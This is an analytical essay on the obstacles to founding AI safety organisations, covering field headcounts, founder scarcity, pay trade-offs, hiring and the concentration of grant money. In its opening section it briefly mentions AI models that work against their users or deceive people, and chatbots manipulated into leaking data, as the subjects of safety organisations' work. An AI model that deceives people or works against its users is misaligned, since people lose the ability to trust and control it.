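# Why it is hard to start an organisation or company in AI safety

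## What is an AI safety venture, and how small is the field?

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, above all severe harm, such as a system escaping its operators' control or helping someone build a weapon. Much of the work happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Universities and governments do some of it, and independent organisations do the rest. An AI safety venture is a new independent company or non-profit whose stated purpose is to reduce harm from AI systems.

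People who try to start an AI safety venture tend to face the same difficulties. Few others want to found anything, so co-founders are scarce. Few funders support this kind of work, few customers will pay for it, and a founder whose first idea fails may not find another. Most writing on the subject comes from founders, funders and members of a few online forums, who know the field from inside and have a stake in it.

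### What the ventures do, and who pays

The ventures have little in common apart from their purpose. Redwood Research, a non-profit that began in 2021, researches AI control, meaning methods for using a model safely even if the model is working against its users. MATS, which began the same year, is a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. PauseAI is an advocacy group that campaigns to halt the training of ever more powerful models. Decode Research makes Neuronpedia, an online platform where researchers can inspect the inner workings of language models. Apollo Research runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and looks especially for models that deceive people. Lakera sells AI security, which protects AI systems already in use. Its software screens messages sent to a company's chatbot and blocks those meant to make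 it misbehave or leak data.

These organisations get their money from grants, sales, investment or a mixture of these. A grant is money given for a stated purpose. The funder, usually a charitable foundation, gets no share of the organisation and does not expect repayment, but it decides whether to give again when the grant runs out. Research non-profits, training programmes and advocacy groups mostly depend on grants. A project that is not a legal entity can still take a grant through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives the money on the project's behalf. The *Founder Toolkit*, an online directory for people starting AI safety organisations, lists Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor that specialises in AI safety projects.

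A security company charges businesses for its software, and an evaluator can charge a lab or a government for its tests, but most of these organisations find sales harder to get.

A company raises investment by selling part of itself. Venture capital funds buy shares in young firms, expecting most to fail and a few to grow enough to repay the whole fund. A company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors is called its seed round, and it usually pays for building a product and finding out whether anyone will buy it. Several venture funds specialise in AI safety, and the *Founder Toolkit* lists some of them, including Juniper Ventures. Some funders, such as the Swiss fund Macroscopic Ventures, both invest in companies and make grants to non-profits. The Astera Institute, a private foundation, invests in companies so that it can later put the capital into AI safety non-profits.

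Any young organisation has to track its runway, the time it can keep operating on the money it has. A non-profit with $600,000 in the bank and costs of $50,000 a month has a runway of one year, and its director must secure the next grant within that time. If the original plan fails, a company can pivot, which means changing its product or its customers. A non-profit can also change course, but its funder gave the money for a particular purpose and will expect an explanation.

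### Counting the people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) is the fullest public count of the field. McAleese published it on the EA Forum on 27 September 2025. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. He counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work for a year.

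In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese estimated that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs). His 2025 estimate was about 1,100 FTEs at roughly 115 organisations. "Technical" here means research on the AI systems themselves, and "non-technical" covers policy, governance and advocacy.

| McAleese's estimates | FTEs, 2022 | FTEs, 2025 | Organisations, 2025 | Yearly growth in organisations | Yearly growth in FTEs |
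|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 70 | 24% | 21% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 45 to 49 | about 30% | about 30% |

(The range for non-technical organisations is there because he posted two slightly different versions.)

He found the organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and compiles a report, and then visited their websites. He estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and recent publications, and called each estimate an intuitive guess. Where only part of an organisation works on AI safety, he guessed the fraction. He then plotted the totals for every year since 2010 and fitted curves to them. The number of technical organisations follows an exponential curve, growing 24% a year and doubling in a little over three years. A straight line fits the number of non-technical organisations better, although their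 growth picked up around 2023. Straight-line growth has no constant percentage rate, so the 30% for non-technical organisations must be an average.

Technical staff numbers have probably grown faster than the estimated 21% a year, because McAleese gave every organisation its present size from the year it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, enters the data with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This method overstates staff numbers in the early years and so understates growth, which McAleese acknowledged when readers raised it. One reader remembered at most 30 people researching catastrophic risks from AI in 2015, while the model has about 50.

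The jump from 400 to 1,100, by contrast, overstates growth. It works out at 40% a year, well above any of the fitted rates, and part of it comes from counting more organisations. Of the 489 non-technical staff in one version of the 2025 data, nearly 300 work at organisations that already existed in 2022, when McAleese put the whole non-technical field at 100. Some of those organisations have grown since, but he had left others out. The earlier post also had an "other" category, which included independent researchers and some academics, and the newer one has no such category. The field has certainly grown, but these counts don't justify much confidence in the claim that it "nearly tripled in three years".

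Readers also disputed individual entries. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, put its technical staff at about 18, where McAleese had 10, and pointed out that the count omitted many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without using the label. The same reader suggested describing the total more accurately as the number of people at AI safety organisations. Someone from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, thought McAleese's count of 25 people there was too high, because perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of very powerful AI. Overall, the total seems more likely to be too low than too high. Another reader noticed that McAleese had consistently revised the figures for past years upwards, and estimated from the size of those revisions that the true figure might be 50 to 100%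 higher.

The count is least reliable for the frontier labs. McAleese counts 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. He also lists governance staff at DeepMind and OpenAI, but none at Anthropic. A reader thought that DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people.

Nobody seems to have recounted the whole field since, but there is a newer figure for the labs. For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column of 18 March, Olson (2026) asked the labs how many people they had working on safety. They declined to tell her, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London firm that gathers business data from public sources. Mint's version of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that Glass.ai found 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, a little over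 3% of their more than 11,000 employees.

Glass.ai found 119 of them at Anthropic, about three times McAleese's number. Part of the gap comes from Glass.ai's broader definition, which included people on temporary fellowships, outsiders who report bugs for a reward, and staff whose job is to keep chatbots from damaging users' mental health. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to supply their own. Anthropic argued that all its main teams do safety work, which may well be true but is impossible to check from outside.

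Without the frontier labs, university groups, government bodies and the one large foundation, McAleese's list has roughly 650 people in fewer than 80 companies and non-profits. This is the more relevant count for someone thinking of founding an organisation. Many of these organisations are tiny. More than half of all entries on his technical list, of any type, have five people or fewer. Even if the reader who suspected a large undercount was right and the true figures are double, the field outside the big institutions has only some 1,300 people. One participant in the discussion compared McAleese's total with Britain's green jobs, which came to 690,900 FTEs in 2023. Another replied that it is hard to know what to compare the field with, since the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people and the law of gravitation took one. That is a fair point about research, but it applies less to a founder,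 who needs enough colleagues, customers and funders however many people the science requires.

### Six obstacles

An early attempt to say why this is a hard place to start anything came from Heramb Podar, who posted *Why building ventures in AI Safety is particularly challenging* on the EA Forum on 6 November 2023. On his forum profile he gives his position as AI policy research fellow and student, at the Center for AI and Digital Policy and IIT Roorkee, an Indian engineering university. He began from a surplus. More people want to work in AI safety than the existing organisations can absorb, so capable applicants collect rejections and drift away. New organisations could take them in, and he gave six reasons why founders find it hard to build them:

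1. Funders and peers in effective altruism expect a detailed plan for a project's impact, which puts off founders who would rather try something quickly and adjust.
2. Most of the organisations a venture could sell to are non-profits, with tight budgets and slow purchasing.
3. The idea space is infertile: with so few researchers, funders and organisations about, a founder whose first idea fails has little to pivot to.
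4. Suitable founders are scarce, because people who worry about AI mostly want to work on the problem directly, and entrepreneurs see a small field with more risk than reward.
5. The market is small, and so is the pool of funders for those who would live on grants.
6. Specialised tools cost a lot to develop and call for rare expertise.

The second, third and fifth of these stem from the field's small size, so growth in the field would probably ease all three.

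Podar's essay is useful as a list of things to check, and he claimed little more for it. He wrote that it drew on his own interactions in AI safety and effective altruism and that its arguments might become outdated as the field changed. He gave no count of failed ventures, no interviews with founders and no figures from funders. The timing also matters, because he was writing a year after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruist causes, and well before grant money for AI safety began to grow rapidly in 2026.

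Podar's piece drew only two comments, both good. Podar had in mind three types of venture: infrastructure for researchers, new research or fellowship organisations, and advocacy. The first commenter asked where an insurer of AI products would fit. An insurer would have a commercial reason to study AI risks in detail, and could offer lower premiums to customers who adopted a given safety measure. The commenter thought that anyone who stays within Podar's three types will fail to find good start-up ideas, partly because other people are already doing those things. The second commenter proposed selling safety products to ordinary businesses, which avoids most of the difficulties Podar lists, and then described how this might go wrong. Customers might want something other than safety, and the founder might find reasons to supply it rather than fire the staff and tell friends and family that their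 money is gone.

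## Why do so few people found one?

Admission figures support Podar's account of a surplus of applicants. MATS admitted 33% of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd. Zurek's research for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) suggests that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3%. Yet funders say they can't find founders. Luke Muehlhauser leads AI governance and policy grants at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. He wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) that funders get no promising applications for most of the work they would like to support.

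There is much less evidence for the shortage of founders than for the surplus of applicants. Muehlhauser was advertising for a recruiter to find founders, so he had a reason to stress the gap. Zurek looked for solid evidence that the field has too few founders and found only anecdotes and reasoning from vague information. She guessed that a few dozen organisations at most start each year. MATS reports that 10% of the people who took part before 2025 later founded an AI safety organisation, which seems a high rate for a research fellowship. So founders are few compared with the projects funders want and the number of applicants, but nobody has shown that people in AI safety are less likely to found organisations than people elsewhere.

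### The surplus of applicants

In September 2023, shortly after co-founding Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn wrote in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that the applicants in Apollo's hiring round at the time could probably staff a handful of new organisations. He guessed that there were between 2 and 20 capable people for every place. The lower figure counts those who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one adds those who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor. He said he had no solid method for the estimate, and he kept the hiring numbers behind it private.

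Rejected job applicants can try to live on small grants and do research alone, but Hobbhahn thought this suited very few of them. Someone with a family or an established career is unlikely to take the risk, and most people work better in a team. He also thought a failed organisation would do the field little harm. Its staff would otherwise have done no safety work or joined a team making AI more powerful, and they could take what they had learned to another employer.

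Hobbhahn wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years, because he expected AI capable of transforming the economy by 2033 or earlier. He thought existing organisations might manage tenfold growth in four years, but that the faster rate would need new ones. Even tenfold growth in four years is 78% a year, far above any of McAleese's estimates.

Existing organisations could absorb the surplus by hiring more people. One of Hobbhahn's readers, who once thought they should, asked people at a few organisations why they weren't doing it. They answered that a larger organisation is harder to manage and slower to change direction, and that one project's bad reputation spreads to the others. John Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research in late 2025, concluded that technical organisations also lack senior people to supervise junior ones. An organisation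 with four senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors has room for only twelve juniors, however much money it has. Once those places are filled, it hires only people who need little supervision until it finds or trains another supervisor.

Hobbhahn suggested that few people can both run an organisation and direct research, and that the big labs hire most of those who have learned to lead research. He also suspected that after FTX collapsed, funders were waiting for good proposals while potential founders held back because they saw less money available. Many people, he said, were "lurking", meaning that they would quickly join a new organisation but wouldn't start one.

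The comments under his post contain some examples. A machine-learning engineer who had managed a team wrote that alignment organisations had been rejecting him for a year and a half, and that he would love to start one himself. He later added that the comment had got him a good position in the field, which may have kept him from founding an organisation. Another reader had applied to incubators and venture funds without success, and thought a co-founder would have helped. Ajeya Cotra, who then ran Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, explained that her organisation set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's training or career change. This gave people choosing between the two another reason not to start an organisation.

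Much has changed since 2023, including the amount of funding available. The head of AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving said in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that the funder had committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Jesse Hoogland's work on singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how neural networks learn, was one of the two research projects that Hobbhahn said deserved $500,000 or more. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Hoogland's organisation, Timaeus, started with $143,000 in August 2023. It later merged with Resolution, a new alignment research organisation to which Coefficient Giving has granted $160 million.

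The surplus has also changed. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, most of them early in their careers. Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years, as AI takes over the routine parts of research. Senior people, whom funders most readily trust with an organisation, remain scarce. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, previously worked at DeepMind and was then a research director at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as he recounts in *Reflections on AISI*. A rejected fellowship applicant usually has far less experience. Hobbhahn was right that the field wasted talent, but most of the people it overlooked may not have been able to found an organisation, at least not without several more years of experience.

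### Status and temperament

Kidd thinks the field itself turns people away from founding. He argued this in *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place. He declared an obvious conflict of interest, since he is a founder and his job is to enlarge the field. He also called the post a set of "hot takes" with less substantiation than he would like, and credited ChatGPT as co-author.

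Kidd's first point is that members of the movements that popularised AI safety admire original research more than building an organisation. Those movements were led largely by academics and by technology workers who didn't manage anyone. He borrowed the terms "wizard power", the ability to make discoveries, and "king power", the ability to recruit and direct large numbers of researchers, and thought the community valued the first far more. As evidence he pointed to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose podcast features AI safety founders mainly when they also do a lot of research. Many of the best-known founders do a lot of research, including Hobbhahn and Redwood's Buck Shlegeris. An ambitious newcomer who looks at them will probably conclude that the way to gain status is to publish.

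According to Kidd, research jobs also tend to pay better and offer better access to advisers and to the shared offices where grantmakers meet people. He credited a workshop in the winter of 2021–22 with giving him the connections he needed to expand MATS. People outside those circles find it harder to impress funders.

Kidd's argument about temperament is more speculative. People who take catastrophic risks from AI seriously tend to be sceptical, cautious and fond of theory, whereas a founder has to court investors and release a product before it is ready. If these dispositions rarely occur together, few people who worry about AI will be suited to starting a company, even before status or pay has any effect. Zurek likewise supposes that people who devote their careers to reducing risk probably don't enjoy taking risks. The idea is plausible, but neither Kidd nor Zurek offers any measurements,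 and the MATS alumni figure is some evidence against it.

Kidd also blamed grantmakers for holding back young organisations, sometimes deliberately, because they believed fast growth was dangerous. An influential 2022 memo had argued against turning AI safety into a mass movement, because newcomers would dilute its quality. Frontier labs kept doubling or tripling in size every year after that.

The only numbers in Kidd's case come from MATS. Applications to be a mentor were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and applications to be a fellow by 1.8, while the number of researchers working in the field grew by only 1.25. (An earlier version of the post gave 1.5 for mentors.) Kidd wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. At a factor of 1.25 a year, it would become about six times larger. Growing tenfold would require a factor of 1.33 a year, and growing a hundredfold would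 require 1.78.

He concluded that training programmes and founders are the main constraints. The figures show that interest is growing faster than employment, but not why. Too few founders, too few supervisors or a growing share of unsuitable applicants would each produce that pattern. Zurek agrees with Kidd about status, noting that corporations and political parties are full of people competing to lead, while AI safety rewards its leaders little more than its researchers. But she relied heavily on material from Kidd and MATS and had been in the field for only four months, so her agreement adds little independent evidence.

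### What Kidd's critics said

The most forceful reply questioned who counts as a founder. Its author, whom Kidd credited with long experience of choosing grantees at the Long-Term Future Fund, thought the central examples were the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Next came the former staff of the research group Epoch AI who started Mechanize, a company set up to automate the whole economy. On this view, AI safety has produced some of the most successful founders in the world, and the problem is what they built. A critical essay, *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, describes how, after Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, the safety community sent engineers to the company and wealthy allies invested in it. The company later turned towards selling its models.

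Kidd answered with a different list, which included Redwood, Apollo and METR, an organisation that tests how capable and dangerous new models are. He counted about 150 organisations that promote safety, and knew of only two start-ups from the safety community, Mechanize and Calaveras, that sell labs simulated tasks for training models. The critic expected many more such start-ups within a year or two, because the business had only recently become very profitable, and thought that young people told to start something "in AI safety" would tend to end up in it.

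The same critic thought Kidd had misidentified the constraint. Anyone who just wants the field to grow can join Anthropic or DeepMind, which can employ many people. In the critic's view, the field needs founders who understand the problem well enough to choose a direction without a market to correct them, and they should prove it first by writing in public. Rapid growth could make such people harder to find, because applicants learn to imitate whatever selectors reward. Kidd replied that MATS had raised its standards every year, and cited its falling acceptance rate. The critic was unconvinced, since the rate would also fall if more people were trying to game the selection process. Someone who had taken part in the fourth and eighth rounds of MATS thought quality had slipped slightly. Most people they met in the eighth were very concerned about catastrophic risk, but a few seemed never to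 have thought about it.

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, argued that a founder must constantly decide what is worth doing, with no mentor to defer to and often no clear sign when a decision was wrong. He therefore recommended founding only after some time in the field, and worried that loud encouragement would mostly reach junior people. He also disputed Kidd's premise, saying that founding already brings plenty of status once an organisation has some momentum. Kidd thought that people learn to found by doing it, and reminded Nanda that he had little mentoring experience when MATS first recruited him. Another reader asked whether Apollo had anyone highly experienced at the start. The best example anyone offered was its chief operating officer, who joined shortly afterwards and, a different reader noted, had no visible background in AI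 safety.

A commenter, Cleo, argued that safety founders ought to be cautious, so the temperament Kidd regretted might be the right one. An investor who puts $1 million into each of ten companies can lose at most $10 million, while a single success may return $50 million, so backing people who take wild risks makes sense. In AI safety, one failure can do harm that far exceeds the grant, for example by speeding up dangerous capabilities or discrediting the cause with politicians. Cleo also cited the unilateralist's curse. If twenty people could each launch a risky project and nineteen judge it harmful, the most optimistic one launches it anyway, so harmful projects happen more often than if the group decided together.

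Kidd replied that most safety ventures would struggle to do serious harm, because the whole economy already puts so much effort into making AI more powerful. He made exceptions for a new frontier lab and a toxic advocacy group. He seems right about fellowships and most research groups, but a venture can do harm without building anything dangerous. Another commenter helped recruit people into safety research at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's clearest effect on anyone was to persuade an uninterested participant that AI safety mattered. Within months, that participant had left an unrelated job to work on capabilities at OpenAI.

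This disagreement may affect who founds organisations. People persuaded by Cleo's argument will hesitate, even though their caution would have been useful in a founder, and people who have never considered it will go ahead.

### What a founder gives up

For a capable safety researcher, the opportunity cost of founding an organisation, meaning the best alternative given up, is often a job at a frontier lab. In 2023, Hobbhahn proposed that funders offer new groups $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, to cover salary, an office, equipment and computing. To illustrate with assumed figures, a founder who draws $150,000 a year and turns down a lab offer worth $500,000 a year in salary and shares gives up $350,000 a year.

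A founder who spends the first six months unpaid while raising a grant earns $375,000 over three years, which is $1,125,000 less than the $1.5 million they would earn at the lab. The founder of an ordinary start-up may accept a similar loss in exchange for shares. A one-in-ten chance that the shares become worth $12 million is worth $1.2 million on average, which covers the loss. The founder of a non-profit owns nothing that could grow in value to make up for it. Doubling the founder's pay to $300,000 a year would reduce the loss to $750,000. Coefficient Giving now encourages the organisations it funds to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for staff, which should narrow the gap but not close it.

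Founding an organisation can mean giving up more than a salary. A lab's safety researcher has colleagues to learn from and enough computing power for large experiments, and may already be doing work that reduces risk. Leaving makes sense only if the new organisation would do more good than the old job, which is hard to know in advance. Commenting on Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Buhl, who had done some incubator work, said that it is hard to find someone talented enough to found an organisation who isn't already doing something equally good or better. Coefficient Giving disagrees, at least about the labs. It believes that many people there could achieve more by starting their own projects, and it has begun to seek them out.

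Delays matter more to people who believe very powerful AI will arrive soon. If a new organisation needs 18 months to raise money, hire staff and produce anything useful, that is 15% of the remaining time for a founder who expects powerful AI in ten years, but half for one who expects it in three. If the first plan fails and a second takes as long to set up, the founder with three years will have no time left. The same person could contribute within weeks or months by joining an existing organisation.

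Funders draw the opposite conclusion from the same belief. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need calendar time to hire and make plans, so money today is worth more than money in two years. EA Funds, a group of charitable funds that makes grants to AI safety projects, cites an argument that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether the field reaches a meaningful size in time. Hobbhahn also wanted more organisations partly because he thought time was short. These are good reasons for someone already set on founding an organisation to do it now, but they are less persuasive to someone still deciding, who may conclude that it is already too late to build anything slowly. Quicker grants would help such a person. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new institute 12 days after first speaking to him, although he has a Fields Medal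 and most founders should expect a longer wait.

### Hiring against the labs

A founder who accepts all this must then persuade others to do the same. The first employees need to work without much supervision, because the founders are the only supervisors. Established employers want the same people. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that hiring managers most wanted staff who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* notes that some jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but that only a small fraction are suitable and these tend to receive several offers. A start-up's preferred candidate may therefore also have an offer from a lab, and the next best may be much weaker.

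The labs can pay more than start-ups. Cleo pointed out that they also have less need to check whether a recruit shares their purpose, since one uncommitted engineer among thousands makes little difference. In a team of four, one such person can change what the organisation does. Kidd added that Anthropic struggles to find people who care about its mission, particularly for its safety teams, so even the largest employers are competing for the people start-ups most need.

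New organisations also find it harder to judge applicants. Teichman's interviewees trusted direct experience of working with someone, or the word of a colleague whose standards they knew, far more than interviews or publications. A founder who has spent years at a lab can judge dozens of people this way, but one from outside can judge few and has to rely on interviews and publications at the stage when a bad hire does the most damage.

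Before starting Apollo, Hobbhahn worried that he wouldn't find people to run its operations, such as finance, contracts and recruitment, but he soon found that plenty of good people wanted these jobs. By 2026, Zurek reported that operations posts were among the hardest in the field to fill, especially senior ones. Organisations wanted people who were both experienced and committed to AI safety, but candidates were mostly committed juniors or experienced people with no particular interest in the cause. Almost every operations job in a small organisation requires some knowledge of the field, so founders can't easily hire an experienced manager from another industry instead. Until they find the right person, founders do the accounts and recruiting themselves, which leaves less time for their research or product.

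## How concentrated is the grant money, and what does that mean for a founder?

More than half of the grant money for AI safety comes from one funder. Manifund, a website where people post projects and donors choose which to support, lists the main funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). These are its figures as of 1 November, in millions of dollars, with shares and totals calculated from them.

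| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 54% | No, but runs open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 13% | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 11% | No |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | 5% | No |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | 5% | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 3% | Yes |
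| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2% | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 2% | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 1% | No |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 1% | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | 1% | Yes |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | under 1% | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | under 1% | Yes |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | | |

Coefficient Giving mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and, since 2026, from Moskovitz.

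### Measuring the concentration

Coefficient's share of the listed total was 72% in 2025 and should fall to 54% in 2026. The largest funder's share doesn't show how the rest of the money is divided, so economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of all the funders' percentage shares. The index is 10,000 (100²) if one funder provides all the money, and 1,000 (10 × 10²) if ten funders provide equal amounts.

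Squaring each funder's percentage share and adding the results gives a concentration index of roughly 5,400 for 2025. Coefficient's 72.2% share contributes about 5,220, Longview's contributes 112, and all the others together contribute fewer than 80. The index for 2026 is about 3,300. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, which is 1.8 for 2025 and 3 for 2026. So a founder looking at a list of thirteen funders is in a market about as concentrated as one with three equal funders.

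Manifund warns that many of its figures are best guesses. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain of the large ones, because the foundation still hasn't published a list of the safety-related grants it said it was finalising in June. Without that money, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62%.

Coefficient Giving's figure for 2025 also depends on what counts as AI safety. Manifund added up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophic risks more generally. Coefficient's own figure for spending on technical safety, security and building the field is $351 million. Using that lower figure would reduce its share to 69% and the index to about 5,000, so the grant money would still be highly concentrated.

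Some money appears in the table twice, because some grantees make grants of their own. Coefficient supports BlueDot, for example, which is also a grantmaker. The table also understates how much comes from one couple, since Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. It leaves out government funders too, such as those behind the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million that pools public money with contributions from companies and foundations.

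A founder whom no funder has approached has even fewer options. The six funders that take general applications expect to give $142 million in 2026, under 8% of the total. Coefficient invites applications for particular kinds of work, but most of the others look for grantees themselves. Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals, and the OpenAI Foundation offers no way to apply for AI safety money.

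The number of funders a founder can approach also depends on how much they need. BlueDot gives new projects up to $200,000, Manifund's grants go up to $500,000, and the Transformative AI Fund typically gives $10,000 to $150,000. Someone who needs $100,000 for a trial can therefore apply to several funders, but an organisation that needs $3 million a year has far fewer options, and Coefficient is by far the largest of them. A young organisation is likely to depend most on one funder when it has spent its first small grant and wants to grow.

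### What one refusal can do

Suppose a project has a 30% chance of getting a grant from any one funder. If five funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 83%. If the other four copy the first funder's decision, the chance is still 30%.

There is some evidence that other funders copy Open Philanthropy, though it is old and informal. In the comments on Hobbhahn's 2023 post, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which then made many of the field's small grants, had the impression that most other large funders lacked either the technical knowledge or the courage to back projects Open Philanthropy hadn't funded, especially in technical safety. He thought they instead saved their money, took cues from Open Philanthropy or chose projects that were obviously safe.

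Two Open Philanthropy employees also chaired the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister fund for effective altruism projects. According to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, both had resigned or planned to, as part of an effort to make the organisations more independent of each other.

A small funder can reasonably pay attention to what a larger one decides, because the larger one has more staff and has probably seen more of the competing proposals. But a refusal may be weak evidence about a project's quality. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) adds that Good Ventures sometimes declines outstanding opportunities, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy, because they fall outside its scope.

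The same article claims that Coefficient can typically offer outside donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. The article was written to attract those donors, so the ratio deserves some caution. But if it is even roughly right, the main funder in AI safety won't pay for some of the field's best projects. A founder who is turned down should find out whether the project was out of scope or judged too weak, and tell the next funder.

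SFF partly offsets this concentration by giving about 40 people, whom it calls Speculators, budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants. A founder can get one by persuading a single Speculator. More than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one of these grants.

### Building to one funder's taste

A founder who depends on one funder has good reason to propose what that funder already believes in. This matters most when the funder is wrong or slow. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to act on its view that AI advances were making technical safety work more valuable. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been supporting such work independently in the meantime.

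Its attitude to new organisations has changed too. In 2023, Ajeya Cotra wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety and would be excited to fund some new organisations, but that founders wouldn't necessarily find it easy to raise money from it. By September 2026 the funder was publicly calling for founders. A founder with the same idea and abilities could have had a very different reception three years apart.

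In policy work, who funds a group can affect whether its work succeeds. Coefficient Giving argues that right-of-centre groups benefit from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and that groups working on European policy benefit from European ones. A large grant from a Californian foundation may make some politicians less willing to listen to the group that receives it.

Many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any one source. That is a sensible rule, but they can't all follow it using only grants from the funders in the table. In 2025, Coefficient gave $409 million and the others gave $157 million, so the others would have had to give another $252 million to match it. The estimated gap for 2026 is $148 million. Sales, government grants and individual donors can fill part of the gap for some organisations. Others will have to accept depending on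 Coefficient or stay smaller than they could be.

The rule makes a second funder especially valuable. If an organisation won't take more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. A founder who raises $500,000 from other donors could have a budget of $1 million.

### Renewal dates and the collapse of FTX

BlueDot's grants for new projects last 6 to 12 months, while larger grants to established organisations can last much longer. Coefficient recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood. So a new organisation may have to prove itself to funders before it has had time to do much work.

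SFF closed applications for its main 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, more than five months later. An organisation with a one-year grant would have to apply to such a round by its seventh month, with perhaps half a year of work to show, and a rejection would leave it almost no time to approach other funders. Coefficient aims to decide within three months on some of its open calls, but even then the founder has to start raising the second year's money well before the first year ends.

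A funder's approval may not be final. In the weeks after SFF announced its 2026 recommendations, it reduced the total by about $1.4 million. It also publicly withdrew the recommendation for one recipient because of statements he had made.

The worst case so far was the FTX Future Fund. It began in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange and seemed likely to give the field a second very large funder. The launch post, *Announcing the Future Fund*, promised at least $100 million that year and said up to $1 billion was possible in principle. By mid-June the fund had, by its own count, made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 in AI worth about $20 million.

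The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quoted their open letter, which said there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". The American Bankruptcy Institute later summarised a Reuters report that some university researchers never received the money they had been promised. Others were trying to repay grants before anyone could order them to.

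*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, citing the New York Times, reports that FTX had given or promised over $530 million to more than 70 AI-related organisations. But $500 million of that went to Anthropic, which left little more than $30 million for all the others.

An organisation that spends $50,000 a month and has $200,000 in the bank and another $400,000 promised may appear to have a year's runway. If the promised money never arrives, it has four months, and if it must also return $100,000 it has already received, it has two. The risk of repayment lasted well beyond the first weeks after the exchange FTX collapsed. GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers* reported that in 2023 FTX's new managers were looking into $6.5 million that FTX had given to the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

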